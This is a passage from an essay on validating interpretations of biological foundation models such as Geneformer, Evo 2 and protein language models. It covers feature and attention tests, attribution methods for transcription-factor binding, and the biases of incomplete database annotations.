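He also tested the model by switching off attention heads, which are separate sets of attention weights. Geneformer has 18 heads in each of its 18 layers, and he ranked all 324 by how well they matched TRRUST. Switching off the best 50 left the score at 0.701, which is not significantly different from 0.704. Switching off 20 heads at random lowered it slightly more, to 0.697. The intervention did have an effect, because heads that matched TRRUST affected the model's output 23 times as much as the same number of random heads. Geneformer does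 use these heads, but their match with TRRUST was a poor guide to what it uses them for.

Whether attention outperforms correlation depends on the dataset. In RPE1, a retinal cell line, attention scored 0.748 and correlation 0.658. In K562 cells where researchers had switched genes on instead of silencing them, attention scored 0.55 and correlation 0.65. A researcher with only one of these datasets could have concluded that whichever method scored higher there was better in general. Variation alone consistently beat both methods when researchers silenced genes, scoring 0.866 in RPE1.

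The two studies share an author, a model and much of their data, so they are not independent, but they have different weaknesses. The attention study doesn't rely on TRRUST for its answers, and the feature study looks at activations that attention weights could miss. Both found good agreement with databases but little sign of causal knowledge in experiments.

### Evo 2's prophage feature

Controlled edits can change an interpretation without any laboratory work. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, 2025 preprint) describes an SAE feature, f/19746, that is active on prophages in many bacteria. A prophage is the DNA of a virus that has inserted itself into a bacterium's genome. The team found the feature by searching for ones unusually active on stretches of DNA with a given annotation. In the gut bacterium *E. coli*, it is active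 on the annotated prophages, including one that no longer functions.

The feature also fires in CRISPR arrays, which bacteria use to record past infections. These arrays are short, identical repeats separated by spacers, and many spacers are fragments of DNA from viruses that once attacked the cell or its ancestors. A feature that detects viral DNA should fire on spacers, so at first this seems to be strong support for the label, especially since spacers are short and nobody had marked them as prophage.

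There are at least two explanations. Evo 2 might detect the viral fragments (spacers) themselves, perhaps because it memorised viral genomes in training, or it might detect the array and classify whatever lies between the repeats as viral. To test this, Brixi and colleagues replaced the spacers with scrambled sequences that no longer resembled any virus. The feature still fired, and it also fired just after the last repeat in the array.

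They take this to mean that Evo 2 associates spacers with viruses and has not simply memorised viral sequences. The result also rules out the simplest label, because within a CRISPR array the feature doesn't depend on the DNA being viral. A better description would be "a place where viral DNA usually sits". No database match could have shown this, because the repeats and the viral fragments nearly always occur together in real genomes. The reverse edit, which keeps the spacers and scrambles the repeats, would test the new description directly. The scrambling result doesn't explain what activates the feature inside prophages, which have no repeats of this kind.

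Another feature from the preprint shows that an edit isn't always an independent test. Brixi and colleagues introduced mutations into thousands of human genes and found a feature, f/24278, that responds more to severe mutations than to mild ones. The severe mutations either change how every later letter in the gene is read or cut the protein short. But the researchers found this feature by searching for one that reacted to such mutations, so an independent test would need new genes or new kinds of damage.

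Outside researchers have since tested the prophage feature on new genomes. *LAMBDA* (Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues, 2026) ran it on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. In some genomes it fired cleanly on the prophages. In others it was noisy throughout, or fired in scattered places unrelated to prophages. After smoothing and filtering, the signal scored 0.636 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. A classifier trained on Evo 2's activations scored 0.680, and geNomad, a conventional tool for finding viral DNA, scored about 0.79.

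A score of 0.636 is respectable for a feature that nobody trained to detect prophages. Still, a few good examples in *E. coli* are not enough to interpret the feature, because the clean and noisy genomes would support quite different descriptions of it. Missing annotations may explain part of the shortfall. Lindsey and colleagues reviewed 305 unannotated regions that at least two models had flagged. They judged 22 to be likely viruses, and many others looked like different kinds of mobile DNA.

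These tests don't show whether Evo 2 uses the feature when it predicts the next DNA letter. Researchers would have to switch the feature off or force it on to find out. Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2*, published with the preprint, describes only early success in steering the model's output through its features and calls this considerably harder than steering a language model.

### Taking an interpretation to the laboratory

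Laboratory work on biological models often tests what the model produces, not what a feature represents. For example, *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, the published version of the Evo 2 study, reports experiments on DNA that the model had generated with the help of other predictive models. The DNA was designed to control which stretches would be open to the cell's machinery, and the experiments confirmed the intended patterns. This is good evidence that the design method works, but it doesn't test whether the labels on Evo 2's features are correct.

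Designing proteins around features comes closer to testing an interpretation. In *Generative Modeling of Intrinsically Disordered Protein Regions by Reinforcing Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Liu, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on 54 million stretches of protein that have no fixed shape, and an SAE on the model's activations. Many such stretches help determine where in the cell a protein gathers. For each of six cell compartments, they picked the 30 features most over-represented in human proteins known to gather there. They then trained the model further, rewarding it for sequences that activated those features. They did the same for two groups of proteins that turn genes up or down.

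The new sequences activated 90% of the chosen features on average. The usual method, which adds the features' directions to the model's activations, activated 24%. If the features capture what draws a protein to a compartment, the new proteins should go there. In most cases, a prediction program indicated that they would. For the nuclear pore, the gateway into the cell's nucleus, it gave the designs an average score of 0.84, compared with 0.42 for natural proteins found there.

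Liu and colleagues point out that this is partly circular, because the program was trained on the same proteins they used to choose the features. They therefore tried a second program, which predicts location only coarsely, and compared its scores for the nucleus and the cytoplasm, the part of the cell around the nucleus. The results broadly fitted the intended locations. They also scrambled the order of the amino acids in their designs while keeping the overall mix. For four of the six compartments, the first program's scores depended largely on the order, so the features had added more than a suitable mix of amino acids.

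These checks are sensible, but each compares one model with another. For one type of gene-activating sequence, a third program predicted that the designed sequences would be roughly twice as strong as natural ones. Such a sequence could be an unusually strong activator, or it could be so unlike natural proteins that the program's prediction is unreliable. Liu and colleagues say that laboratory experiments are still needed. One could attach a fluorescent tag to the designed proteins, put them into living cells and see where they gather, with scrambled versions for comparison. Such an experiment could refute a prediction based on the features' labels. *Sparse Autoencoders in Protein Engineering Campaigns* (Corominas, Stocco and Ferruz, 2025) provides similar evidence for enzymes. Forcing some features on and switching others off while a protein model generated sequences raised the enzymes'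 predicted activity.

Laboratory tests of interpretations appear to be rare in genomics. In Zhou and colleagues' survey of 3,575 genomics papers, only 2.81%, or about 100, used laboratory experiments to validate an interpretation. Most of the papers that did not rely on visual inspection used indirect evidence, such as ChIP-seq data or simplified artificial sequences.

The exact percentage is uncertain. One of the researchers checked the language model's reading of 100 papers by hand and agreed with it 98% of the time, but a random hundred would contain only about three papers with laboratory work, too few to show how reliably the model identified them. Even if the true figure were three times as high, more than nine papers in ten would lack a laboratory test. The search covered abstracts that mentioned genes, proteins or sequencing along with terms such as "feature importance" and "attention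 mechanism". It did not include sparse autoencoders as a term, so the survey describes common practice across computational biology rather than recent work on sparse autoencoders in particular.

Zhou and colleagues warn that testing only a method's most confident predictions in the laboratory reveals nothing about the cases it misses. They recommend sampling at random across the whole range of scores and including known functional sites that the method rated as unimportant. Researchers should also register their choices before the experiment and report every result, including failures. For an SAE, this would mean testing some features with weak or puzzling labels as well as the most striking ones.

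The obvious reason so few do this is cost. Zhou and colleagues accept that laboratory work is too slow and expensive to be the main check on an interpretation, and they would first use computational tests to weed out unreliable ones. Large public datasets reduce the need for new experiments. The K562 data that Kendiukhov used cover more than 640,000 cells and 2,024 silenced genes, and checking another interpretation against them takes only computing time.

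## Whether agreement with biology shows what the model computes

What a model computes can differ from the biology, so a method's results can match the biology but misdescribe the model, or contradict the biology even though they describe the model correctly. Genome models provide a good example of each.

### The tree of life in Evo 2

In 2025 Goodfire reported that Evo 2 contains the evolutionary tree of bacteria. *(Re)Finding A Phylogenetic Manifold In Evo2* (2026), an independent attempt to repeat the work, describes the method. Goodfire sampled stretches of 4,000 letters from more than 2,400 species, covering about 5% of each genome. It ran these through Evo 2 and averaged the activations in one layer, first over the second half of each stretch and then across stretches, to get one vector per species. It then compared the distances between vectors with distances in a reference tree, where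 two species are far apart if their lineages have changed a lot since they split.

The two sets of distances had a rank correlation of 0.80. Goodfire also trained a projection to reduce each vector to a few numbers, so that the angles between species would match their distances in the tree. The correlation was then 0.98, with whole groups of related species held out of the training.

Kendiukhov cited this result when he urged interpretability researchers to work on biological models. He said that nobody had taught Evo 2 about evolution, and that the model had learned how species are related because predicting DNA requires it. The claim that nobody taught it about evolution is not quite right because, according to the replication, the data for a later stage of training contain tags that name an organism's domain, phylum and so on. These tags give nested groups and not branch lengths, but they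 mean that the tree is not fully independent of the training data.

Critics in an online discussion raised a more basic objection. Related species have similar DNA, and almost any sensible representation gives similar vectors to similar DNA. Researchers can therefore infer relatedness from the vectors even if it plays no part in the model's computation.

### A code that computes nothing

The objection is easiest to see in a case that involves no learning. Write each letter of DNA as four numbers, so that A is (1,0,0,0), C is (0,1,0,0), G is (0,0,1,0) and T is (0,0,0,1). This is called one-hot coding, and it turns a sequence of 1,000 letters into a vector of 4,000 numbers. Now compare two sequences of equal length. A position where the letters agree adds nothing to the distance between the vectors. Where they differ, two of the four numbers differ by 1, which adds 1² + 1² = 2 to the squared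 distance. Therefore

$$\|\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{y}\|^2 = 2H$$

where *H* is the number of mismatched letters.

Suppose that evolution consists only of single-letter changes. Two sequences that split recently might differ at 30 positions, giving a squared distance of 60, and two that split earlier might differ at 200, giving 400. Ranking species by these distances will rank them fairly accurately by relatedness, although the code only copies the letters.

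The relation isn't a straight line, because some changes hit positions that have already changed. If every change is equally likely, the expected share of mismatches is

$$p = \tfrac{3}{4}\left(1-e^{-4d/3}\right)$$

where *d* is the average number of changes per position that separate the two sequences. The share is 9% at *d* = 0.1, 55% at *d* = 1 and 70% at *d* = 2, close to the ceiling of 75%. A plot of these distances against the tree would show a smooth curve, which a researcher could easily mistake for something a model had learned.

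Goodfire anticipated part of this objection in a section of its post on separating ancestry from sequence similarity. Averaging already rules out the toy code, because a letter in a stretch from one genome has no counterpart in a stretch from another. *Deep Generative Models for Phylogenetic Inference with Complex Evolutionary Processes* (2026) explains that if the vector at each position represents only its letter, the average over all positions is just the base composition, meaning the proportions of A, C, G and T.

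Base composition still carries some information about ancestry. The share of G and C (the GC content) varies widely among bacteria, and close relatives tend to have similar values. If the vector at each position also records the few letters before it, the average shows how often each run of *k* letters, or k-mer, occurs. These frequencies differ between species, partly because species prefer different three-letter codons for the same amino acid. One critic therefore argued that averaging removes direct sequence similarity but leaves k-mer frequencies and GC content, which correlate with ancestry but don't determine it.

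The evidence on whether Evo 2's vectors encode more than sequence composition is mixed. In *The Geometric Alignment Tax*, Raju (2026) replaced DNA sequences with their counterparts on the opposite strand and measured how closely the pattern of distances among the vectors matched the original. The similarity was 0.88 for real human DNA and 0.14 for artificial DNA. Raju then shuffled the real DNA while preserving each sequence's counts of neighbouring letter pairs. The shuffled DNA recovered 97% of the gap between random and real sequences, and Raju concludes that Evo 2's vectors work like k-mer histograms.

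The results of Civale, Bagdanov and Magi (2026), in *What DNA Foundation Models Learn Beyond Sequence Composition*, suggest the opposite. A linear formula based on six-letter frequencies explained only about 17% of the variation in a typical dimension of a smaller Evo 2 model's vectors, compared with 75% for another genome model, HyenaDNA. Both findings could be true, since composition might dominate the distances between vectors while most single dimensions vary for other reasons. The unexplained variation isn't necessarily useful biology. A classifier given both Evo 2's vectors and the six-letter frequencies did worse on 48 of 57 genomic tasks than one given only the frequencies.

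A more direct test would be to train Goodfire's projection on k-mer frequencies from the same stretches of DNA and score it on the same held-out groups. If this also produced a correlation of about 0.98, we could conclude very little about Evo 2 from Goodfire's result. The correlation might well be lower, because unrelated bacteria often have similar GC content.

### Whether a compact structure is evidence of use

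Kendiukhov replied that the structure Goodfire found is notable for being compact and detectable, which he took as some evidence that the model uses it. He added that his own argument didn't depend on the example. The critic agreed that the structure was evidence of use, but thought it weak because one would expect the same structure in a model that didn't use it. Even a random projection to a few dimensions roughly preserves the distances between points.

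How well a random projection preserves distances depends on its number of dimensions. With *k* dimensions, the relative error in squared distances is typically about √(2/*k*), which is 10% for 200 dimensions but 45% for the 10 used in the replication. A random ten-dimensional projection would therefore distort the tree considerably, so the critic's argument can't explain a correlation of 0.98 on its own. But Goodfire's projection wasn't random, since training selected the directions that best fitted the tree. A good fit shows that such directions exist, but it doesn't show whether Evo 2 uses them.

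The strength of the finding is also unclear. The replication covered 2,458 species and found a rank correlation of 0.105, where Goodfire had found 0.80. After training a projection, it reached 0.504, compared with Goodfire's 0.98. The replicators scored the projection on the same species they used to train it, which should have raised the figure. They suspect that their choice of species lowered their results, because the species came from three blocks of Evo 2's training data and may have covered the tree unevenly. They had only four and a half days and one GPU, so their lower figures don't discredit Goodfire's, but the size of the effect seems to depend heavily on choices that Goodfire's post doesn't specify.

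The critic who raised k-mers also proposed a stricter test: building a tree from the vectors and comparing its branching with that of the accepted tree. *Evolutionary Reasoning Does Not Arise in Standard Usage of Protein Language Models* (Ektefaie, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of this test on two collections containing thousands of sets of related proteins. The score measures how much the branching of the two trees differs, so lower is better. Evo 2 scored 0.84 on both collections. Counting mismatched letters, which is all the toy code does, scored 0.75 on both, and a conventional method that first aligns the sequences scored 0.65 and 0.32.

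This result makes it harder to believe that Evo 2 represents ancestry in a general way that any reasonable measurement would reveal. It does not test Goodfire's claim, because Goodfire averaged over large parts of a genome and trained a projection, while Ektefaie and colleagues used plain distances between vectors for single proteins. Evo 2 also differs in having learned from DNA.

### Decodable and used information

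Even if all these checks had supported Goodfire's claim, they would only have shown that an observer can decode ancestry from Evo 2's activations. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish information that an observer can decode from information that later steps of the computation use. They cite language models that encode grammatical and other linguistic properties their task doesn't require, and findings that a probe's accuracy need not reflect how much a property matters to the model's behaviour. One of Kendiukhov's critics gave the example of a simple classifier that reads a computer's memory during a video game. It could probably tell whether the player is tired, even though the game has no variable for tiredness.

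There is some reason to expect Evo 2 to use information about ancestry. Species prefer different codons, so information about which kind of organism a stretch of DNA comes from should help to predict the next letter. But the codon preferences alone would be enough for this, and it is hard to see how the lengths of the evolutionary branches between species would improve the prediction further.

Researchers could test this by shifting Evo 2's activations along Goodfire's projection, from the region of one bacterial group towards another, and checking whether the predicted DNA takes on the second group's codon preferences. They would need to compare the effect with that of equal-sized shifts in random directions and in directions that track k-mer frequencies. If shifting along the projection had a larger effect than either, that would be good evidence that Evo 2 uses something closer to ancestry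 than to composition. Goodfire's result and the replication both rest on distances between averaged activations, which can't provide such evidence.

### Five methods and five transcription factors

The opposite mistake is to blame a method for something the model does. Zhou and colleagues' test on transcription-factor binding shows how hard this is to avoid. They further trained three genome models (DNABERT-2, HyenaDNA and Nucleotide Transformer v3, or NTv3) to predict binding, then applied five attribution methods, which score the importance of parts of the input.

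In silico mutagenesis changes one letter of the sequence at a time and records how much the prediction changes. LIME alters many letters at random and fits a simple formula to the results. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients compare the sequence with a neutral reference and divide the difference in the model's output among the letters. The categorical Jacobian measures how much changing one position affects the model's predictions at the others.

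The methods agreed only weakly, with average rank correlations below 0.4, but some disagreement is to be expected because they don't all measure the same thing. The categorical Jacobian measures how positions depend on one another, which may have little to do with binding, so its correlation of −0.02 with integrated gradients isn't very surprising. Agreement was also better among the most important letters. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, the closest pair on this measure, shared about 13 of their top 20. However, in silico mutagenesis and LIME both alter the sequence and measure the effect on the same output, yet they correlated at only 0.37, so at least one of them must often give a misleading picture of what affects the prediction.

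### Who is at fault for SP1

On NTv3, the stretches the methods rated highest overlapped fairly well with UniBind's binding sites for CTCF, but hardly at all with those for SP1 and TBP. The SP1 result has at least three possible explanations. The methods may have missed a site that the model uses. The model may not use the site and may respond to base composition instead. Or the label may be wrong, and the model and the method may both have found a real site somewhere else.

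Researchers could distinguish these by editing the sequence and rerunning the model. The table gives the effect on predicted binding that each explanation implies.

| Explanation | Scramble the site in UniBind | Scramble the stretch the method chose | Shuffle the whole sequence, keeping its composition |
|---|---|---|---|
| The method missed the site the model uses | Falls | Little change | Falls |
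| The model uses composition | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| The label is wrong and the model uses a site elsewhere | Little change | Falls | Falls |

Real cases will be messier because SP1 sites often occur in clusters, so a model that uses them may be unaffected by the loss of one. The choice of shuffle also matters. Civale and colleagues use one that preserves every run of six letters. This works well for many purposes, but the core of SP1's preferred pattern, GGGCGG, is six letters long and would survive. A shuffle that preserves only pairs of neighbouring letters would break up most copies and leave the GC content unchanged.

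How UniBind's labels are made matters for the third explanation. Zhou and colleagues call the sites experimentally validated, but the experiment, ChIP-seq, shows only that a factor was attached somewhere within a stretch of perhaps a few hundred letters. Software then infers the exact position by searching the stretch for a good match to the factor's motif, the short pattern it prefers, and records the match if it is strong enough and close enough to the peak of the signal.

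As a result, binding without a recognisable motif gets no label. Only 1,808 of the 15,752 SP1 sequences, or 11%, have a recorded site, compared with 41% for CTCF. If half of the sequences in each set are bound, a model that detected every recorded SP1 site and used nothing else would classify about 61% of sequences correctly. NTv3 classified 87% correctly, so it must often use something else, perhaps copies of the motif that UniBind missed or the general composition of the DNA. For CTCF, the same calculation gives 91%, close to NTv3's 95%.

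Sequence composition is a plausible candidate. Zhou and colleagues matched the unbound sequences to the bound ones by chromosome and length. Most of the human genome has a lower GC content than SP1's targets, so GC content alone should separate many of the bound sequences from the unbound ones.

However, NTv3 generally seems to depend on more than composition. When Civale and colleagues shuffled sequences while preserving six-letter runs, the scores of classifiers based on NTv3's vectors fell by 0.143, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Scores fell by 0.063 for HyenaDNA and 0.024 for DNABERT-2. These results are averages over 57 tasks for models without further training, so they don't show what NTv3 does with SP1 after Zhou and colleagues' training. The second explanation seems the most likely of the three, but the near-zero overlap doesn't prove it.

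### What deletion and insertion can settle

Zhou and colleagues ran two tests that don't depend on UniBind. In the deletion test, they replaced letters with the neutral symbol N, starting with those a method had rated most important, and tracked the model's predicted probability of binding. The score is the average probability over the course of the deletions. If the method has found the letters the model relies on, the probability should fall quickly, which gives a low score. The insertion test starts with a fully masked sequence and restores the most important letters first, so a high score is better.

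For CTCF on NTv3, in silico mutagenesis caused the steepest fall, followed by LIME and integrated gradients. The methods diverged within the first 20 to 50 letters, roughly as expected if the model relies on a short motif. For SP1 and TBP, all five methods had deletion scores near 1.0. Zhou and colleagues conclude that none of them reliably identifies what drives these predictions.

A score near 1.0 shows that the model didn't need the letters a method rated highest, since its prediction stayed confident until almost everything was masked, but a better ranking may not exist. If the model responds to GC content, the evidence is spread over the whole sequence, and the remaining letters will still be rich in G and C after many others are masked. Masking any short list of letters then wouldn't lower the prediction much, so every method would score badly, even an accurate one. The deletion test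 therefore can't show whether the method missed the site or the model uses composition, and it doesn't test whether the label is right.

Predictions for masked sequences may also be meaningless, because models rarely see long runs of N in training. If NTv3 classified a fully masked sequence as bound by SP1, the deletion score would be close to 1.0 whatever the method. The insertion results are evidence against this, because the insertion score would then also be high, but it was markedly lower for SP1 than for the other factors.

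The sign of the scores may also matter. Zhou and colleagues compared the methods using absolute values, so a letter that counts strongly against binding ranks as high as one that counts strongly for it. If they used the same rankings for deletion, removing the letters that count against binding would have raised the probability and masked the effect of removing the others.

A better test for SP1 would be to search, without any attribution method, for a small set of letters whose removal lowers the prediction. If the search found one, the five methods missed it. If a thorough search found none, the evidence is probably spread across many letters, and it makes little sense to ask which short stretch the model relies on.

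### Combining labels with interventions

Proponents of biological testbeds can reasonably reply that the labels can be paired with interventions on the model, and that methods can be tested only where the model demonstrably gets the biology right. CTCF comes close to being an example of this. NTv3 classifies 95% of the test sequences correctly, its prediction falls quickly when researchers mask the letters that the better methods rate highest, and those letters tend to overlap the recorded site. A method that consistently rated other letters highest would probably be wrong about the model, so the labels can help to rank methods in this case.

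Accuracy alone is too weak a condition, as the 87% for SP1 shows. The model has to succeed because of the labelled site. To check this, researchers could scramble the labelled site in each sequence and, separately, other stretches of the same length. They would keep only the sequences where scrambling the site lowers the prediction and scrambling the other stretches has little effect. In those sequences, the site is present in the DNA and the model depends on it. The check would somewhat favour in silico mutagenesis, which also works by editing letters, but it doesn't rely on any of the methods under test.

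Researchers can still use the labels to choose where to intervene, even if all the evidence about what the model computes now comes from the interventions. A sequence of 1,000 letters contains about 500,000 stretches that they could scramble, and UniBind marks one of them before anyone has looked at the model, which is an advantage over starting from the model alone.

But the filter also removes many of the hard cases. CTCF has a long, distinctive motif, and all five methods did reasonably well on it. A ranking based on factors like CTCF may not hold when a model spreads its evidence over many letters, and a researcher won't know in advance whether an unfamiliar model does this.

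The reply is also weaker for SAE features and for structures like Goodfire's tree. An attribution method estimates which letters matter, and researchers can test that estimate directly by editing the sequence. A feature is supposed to be a variable inside the network, and many different internal arrangements could make a prediction depend on the same letters. To test for that variable, researchers have to intervene on the feature itself.

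Even that may not reveal what the feature does. Hu and colleagues distinguish causal relevance, where changing a component changes the behaviour, from causal role, which is the operation the component performs. In zebra finches, temporarily silencing one brain region disrupts singing at once, but singing recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing had disrupted other circuits downstream, which made the region seem more important to singing than it is. Switching off a component can also understate its importance. When researchers switch off attention heads in a language model, later components sometimes partly compensate. Geneformer's features show a similar gap between relevance and role, since switching them off had fairly specific effects, but the responses matched known targets for only 6.2% of transcription factors.

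Hu and colleagues recommend stating what operation a component performs and predicting where an intervention should have an effect and where it shouldn't. Biological labels suit this well. If a feature detects SP1 sites, switching it off should lower predicted binding in sequences that contain a site, but not in equally GC-rich sequences that lack one and that the model still classifies as bound. Forcing it on in a GC-poor sequence should raise predicted binding. UniBind and a count of G and C letters are enough to sort the sequences into these groups beforehand, except where UniBind has missed a site.

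With external labels and interventions of this kind, researchers can mostly determine which parts of the input matter to a model, at least when it relies on a short, well-mapped site. They can also rule out many wrong claims about its internal variables, but several descriptions of a feature may pass every test. They could check which description is correct only in a model whose internal units they had designed themselves.

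## The objection that annotations are partial human categories

Even if a researcher could show that ESM-2 uses a feature, that feature might score badly because the labels are faulty. Critics argue that many labels are missing, because curators haven't recorded most of what is true of most proteins, and that many existing labels are too broad or too narrow to describe what a model has learned. They also argue that the categories reflect what biologists chose to study and name. If all this is right, a high F1 score shows only that a feature matches the labels in a database, and a low score may show very little about the feature.

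The objections that labels are missing and that categories are human need different answers, because more curation would supply missing labels but wouldn't change where curators draw boundaries. Biologists' choices about what to study matter most when comparing two methods, because they affect whether missing labels hurt both equally.

### Missing labels

Swiss-Prot labels fewer than 20% of the features that Simon and Zou found, partly because its vocabulary has gaps. One unlabelled feature detects the hexapeptide beta helix, a structure that biologists have named but Swiss-Prot doesn't annotate. Short motifs are another gap. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that the main database of such motifs in plants, animals and fungi held only about 350 in 2025, because identifying them experimentally is slow.

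Even a large vocabulary of concepts can leave most features unlabelled. *RumiFold* tried 562 residue-level and 8,714 protein-level concepts, but the best-labelled of its SAEs had labels for only 21.3% of its features. By contrast, *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee, 2026) found that, for 93% of the features in one layer of ESM-2-8M, the local shape of the protein chain predicts significantly better than chance where the feature fires. For 82% of those features, however, the prediction scored below 0.3 on a scale where 1 is perfect and chance is about 0.01. The share of features with a label depends so much on the standard for labelling that it is a poor measure of an SAE's quality.

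Missing labels also distort the scores of features that do have a label. Databases rarely record that a gene lacks a function (Youngs, Penfold-Brown and colleagues, 2014, *Negative Example Selection for Protein Function Prediction*), and researchers cannot infer this from the absence of a label. A laboratory test that detects a protein's activity is usually conclusive, but a test can fail to detect it for many experimental reasons (Jain, White and Radivojac, 2017, *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*). An unlabelled residue may therefore be a true negative or a positive that nobody has labelled, but F1 counts it as a negative in both cases.

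In an invented case, 100 of 10,000 residues bind zinc. Curators have labelled 60 of those 100, effectively at random. A feature fires on 90 of the zinc-binding residues and on 10 residues that don't bind zinc.

| | Binds zinc, labelled | Binds zinc, unlabelled | Doesn't bind zinc | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 54 | 36 | 10 | 100 |
| Feature silent | 6 | 4 | 9,890 | 9,900 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

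The feature's true precision, recall and F1 are all 0.90. A researcher who has only the labels sees 54 hits and 46 apparent false positives, though 36 of those 46 are real sites that lack labels. Measured precision is therefore 0.54. Recall is still 54/60 = 0.90 because the labelled sites are a fair sample of all the sites, so F1 falls to 0.68. The 40 missing labels are false negatives of the database, but 36 of them are counted as false positives of the feature.

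If curators have labelled a random share *c* of the true sites, a feature's measured precision is *c* times its true precision. Even with full recall, a feature needs a measured precision above one third to pass InterPLM's cut-off, so a perfect feature would normally fail if curators have labelled its concept in fewer than a third of the places where it occurs.

### Calling an error a missing label

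Simon and Zou can reply that some of their features' apparent errors were labels missing from Swiss-Prot. One feature fires on a single residue in the Nudix box, a short motif found in a family of enzymes. All but one of the proteins on which it fired strongly had the Nudix label. InterPro, a database that combines several collections of protein families and domains, lists a Nudix motif for the remaining protein. Another feature fires on a stretch of about 80 residues in peptidase S1 domains, which belong to enzymes that cut other proteins. It also fired on a protein without that label, and InterPro lists the domain there too.

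Both cases are fairly good evidence, because most proteins contain neither a Nudix box nor a peptidase S1 domain, so InterPro would rarely confirm a random false positive. But InterPro confirms only that the motif or domain is somewhere in the protein, not that the feature marks the right place. It is also not fully independent, since it draws on UniProtKB, which includes Swiss-Prot, as Setlur and colleagues note. And it largely works by matching sequences to known patterns, so a match doesn't mean anyone has tested what these proteins do.

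In a third, weaker case, a feature fires on bacterial glycosyltransferases, enzymes that attach sugars to other molecules. Most of these proteins have a text description of their function but no labelled binding sites. In one protein that does have them, the labelled sites lie next to the residues where the feature fires. Simon and Zou used those sites to propose matching ones in the other proteins, but they say these proposals still need validation.

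Later work has looked for missing labels more systematically. *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features* (Silberg, Simon and Zou, 2025) compared the structures of the regions where features fire and found at least 491 annotations missing from CATH, a database that classifies protein structures. Missing labels are therefore common enough to matter. Estimating how often an apparent error is a missing label would also require knowing how many candidates failed the check.

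With this reply, whenever a feature fires on an unlabelled residue, its defenders can say that the curators missed it, and then no database result could ever count against the feature. A reasonable rule would be to count an unlabelled hit as a false positive until it is confirmed by evidence that was not used to find or describe the feature. Researchers should also check a random sample of these hits and report the ones that fail.

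In the invented case, suppose a researcher draws 20 of the 46 apparent false positives and tests each for zinc binding. About 16 should bind it. Applying that rate to all 46 gives an estimated precision of (54 + 0.8 × 46)/100 ≈ 0.91, close to the true 0.90. If the feature were merely imprecise, most of the 20 would fail the test and the estimate would stay low. By this standard, the Nudix and peptidase cases are two confirmed hits, but they were chosen as illustrations and don't justify raising the score of any other feature. The glycosyltransferase sites remain unconfirmed.

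Arguments that unlabelled features are biologically meaningful need the same scrutiny. Kendiukhov found that at least 95% of the unannotated features in his SAEs were active together with annotated ones. But he had sorted nearly all the features into just 6 to 12 groups, so almost any feature would have shared a group with an annotated one. He accepts that showing a feature is "not noise" does not establish that it is "biologically meaningful".

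CAFA, a recurring contest in predicting protein function, prevents special pleading by collecting predictions first and scoring them against experimental results that come in over the next several months. SAE researchers could do the same by publishing a list of suspected missing labels and checking it against a later release of Swiss-Prot. However, a correct prediction about an obscure protein may go untested for many years.

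### Labels of the wrong size

*RumiFold* reports that most of its labelled features detect a protein family or domain but fire on only a few residues of each member. InterPLM counts recall per domain, which keeps such features from failing but also lets features that do different things receive the same label.

Setlur and colleagues describe four features that share the InterPro label "Histidine kinase/HSP90-like ATPase domain". In one protein, the first fires towards both ends of a helix-rich region, the second in the middle of that region, the third on the links between helical regions, and the fourth on the next helical region. When the features fire on the same protein, about 81% of comparisons show no residue in common. A count of labelled concepts would treat all four as duplicates.

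To see how common this is, Setlur and colleagues trained a classifier for each feature to predict from the chain's shape where the feature fires, then compared which measurements the classifiers relied on. In the fourth layer, this comparison distinguished about 78% of the cases with a shared label. That may be an overestimate, because most of the classifiers predicted poorly, and two poor classifiers can easily rely on different measurements by chance. Most of the shapes were also AlphaFold's predictions, which Setlur and colleagues acknowledge could make the comparison circular.

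The right level of detail for judging an SAE depends on the units the model uses, which biology can't determine. Setlur and colleagues began to test this by switching off 200 features and observing how this changed the model's predictions of which residues touch. For many of the features, the relevant aspect of the predicted shape changed more than when they switched off comparable control features.

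Other labels are too coarse to be informative. Phan, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *A longitudinal analysis of function annotations of the human proteome*, found that the Gene Ontology term "protein binding" is the only experimentally supported molecular function for 36% of the human proteins that have any. They put the term's information content at 0.15 bits, which implies that about 90% of those proteins carry it (2^−0.15 ≈ 0.90). A feature could match the label almost perfectly by firing on nearly all of them.

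Some categories have little to do with sequence. The Enzyme Commission system, for example, sorts enzymes by the reaction they catalyse. In *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC*, Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on the SAE features of a large protein model to sort enzymes into the system's seven main classes. They left one subclass at a time out of training and tested the classifier on it. It placed 68% of hydrolases correctly but only 23% of isomerases and 29% of ligases, where guessing would give 14%. They suggest that isomerases and ligases are harder because the enzymes in each class share a type of reaction but not a particular catalytic machinery. The benchmark also has fewer of these enzymes, but it has similarly few lyases, and the classifier placed 47% of those correctly. If their explanation is right, an SAE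 that accurately showed how the model represents isomerases would score badly against the official class.

### What biologists chose to study

Labels are also spread very unevenly across genes. *Pathway Analysis Interpretation in the Multi-Omic Era* reports that the gene for transforming growth factor beta 1 is annotated with more than 1,000 Gene Ontology terms, while 611 protein-coding genes have none. *Gene annotation bias impedes biomedical research* (Haynes, Tomczak and Khatri, 2018) measures this unevenness with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every gene has equally many annotations and approaches 1 if a single gene has them all. For human genes, the coefficient rose from 0.25 in 2001 to 0.47 in 2017, even though the number of annotations grew nearly sixfold.

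Haynes and colleagues describe how the imbalance sustains itself. When an experiment turns up hundreds of interesting genes, researchers use the Gene Ontology to make sense of them. They follow up the genes with informative annotations and ignore the ones the database doesn't help them interpret, so the well-annotated genes gain more annotations. Across 104 human conditions, the number of papers linking a gene to a disease had essentially no correlation (−0.003) with the strength of the evidence from gene activity. Phan and colleagues add that funders avoid risky topics and academic careers reward quick results. They found that inequality in annotation stayed high from 2013 to 2022, although it fell for molecular function among proteins that already had annotations in 2013.

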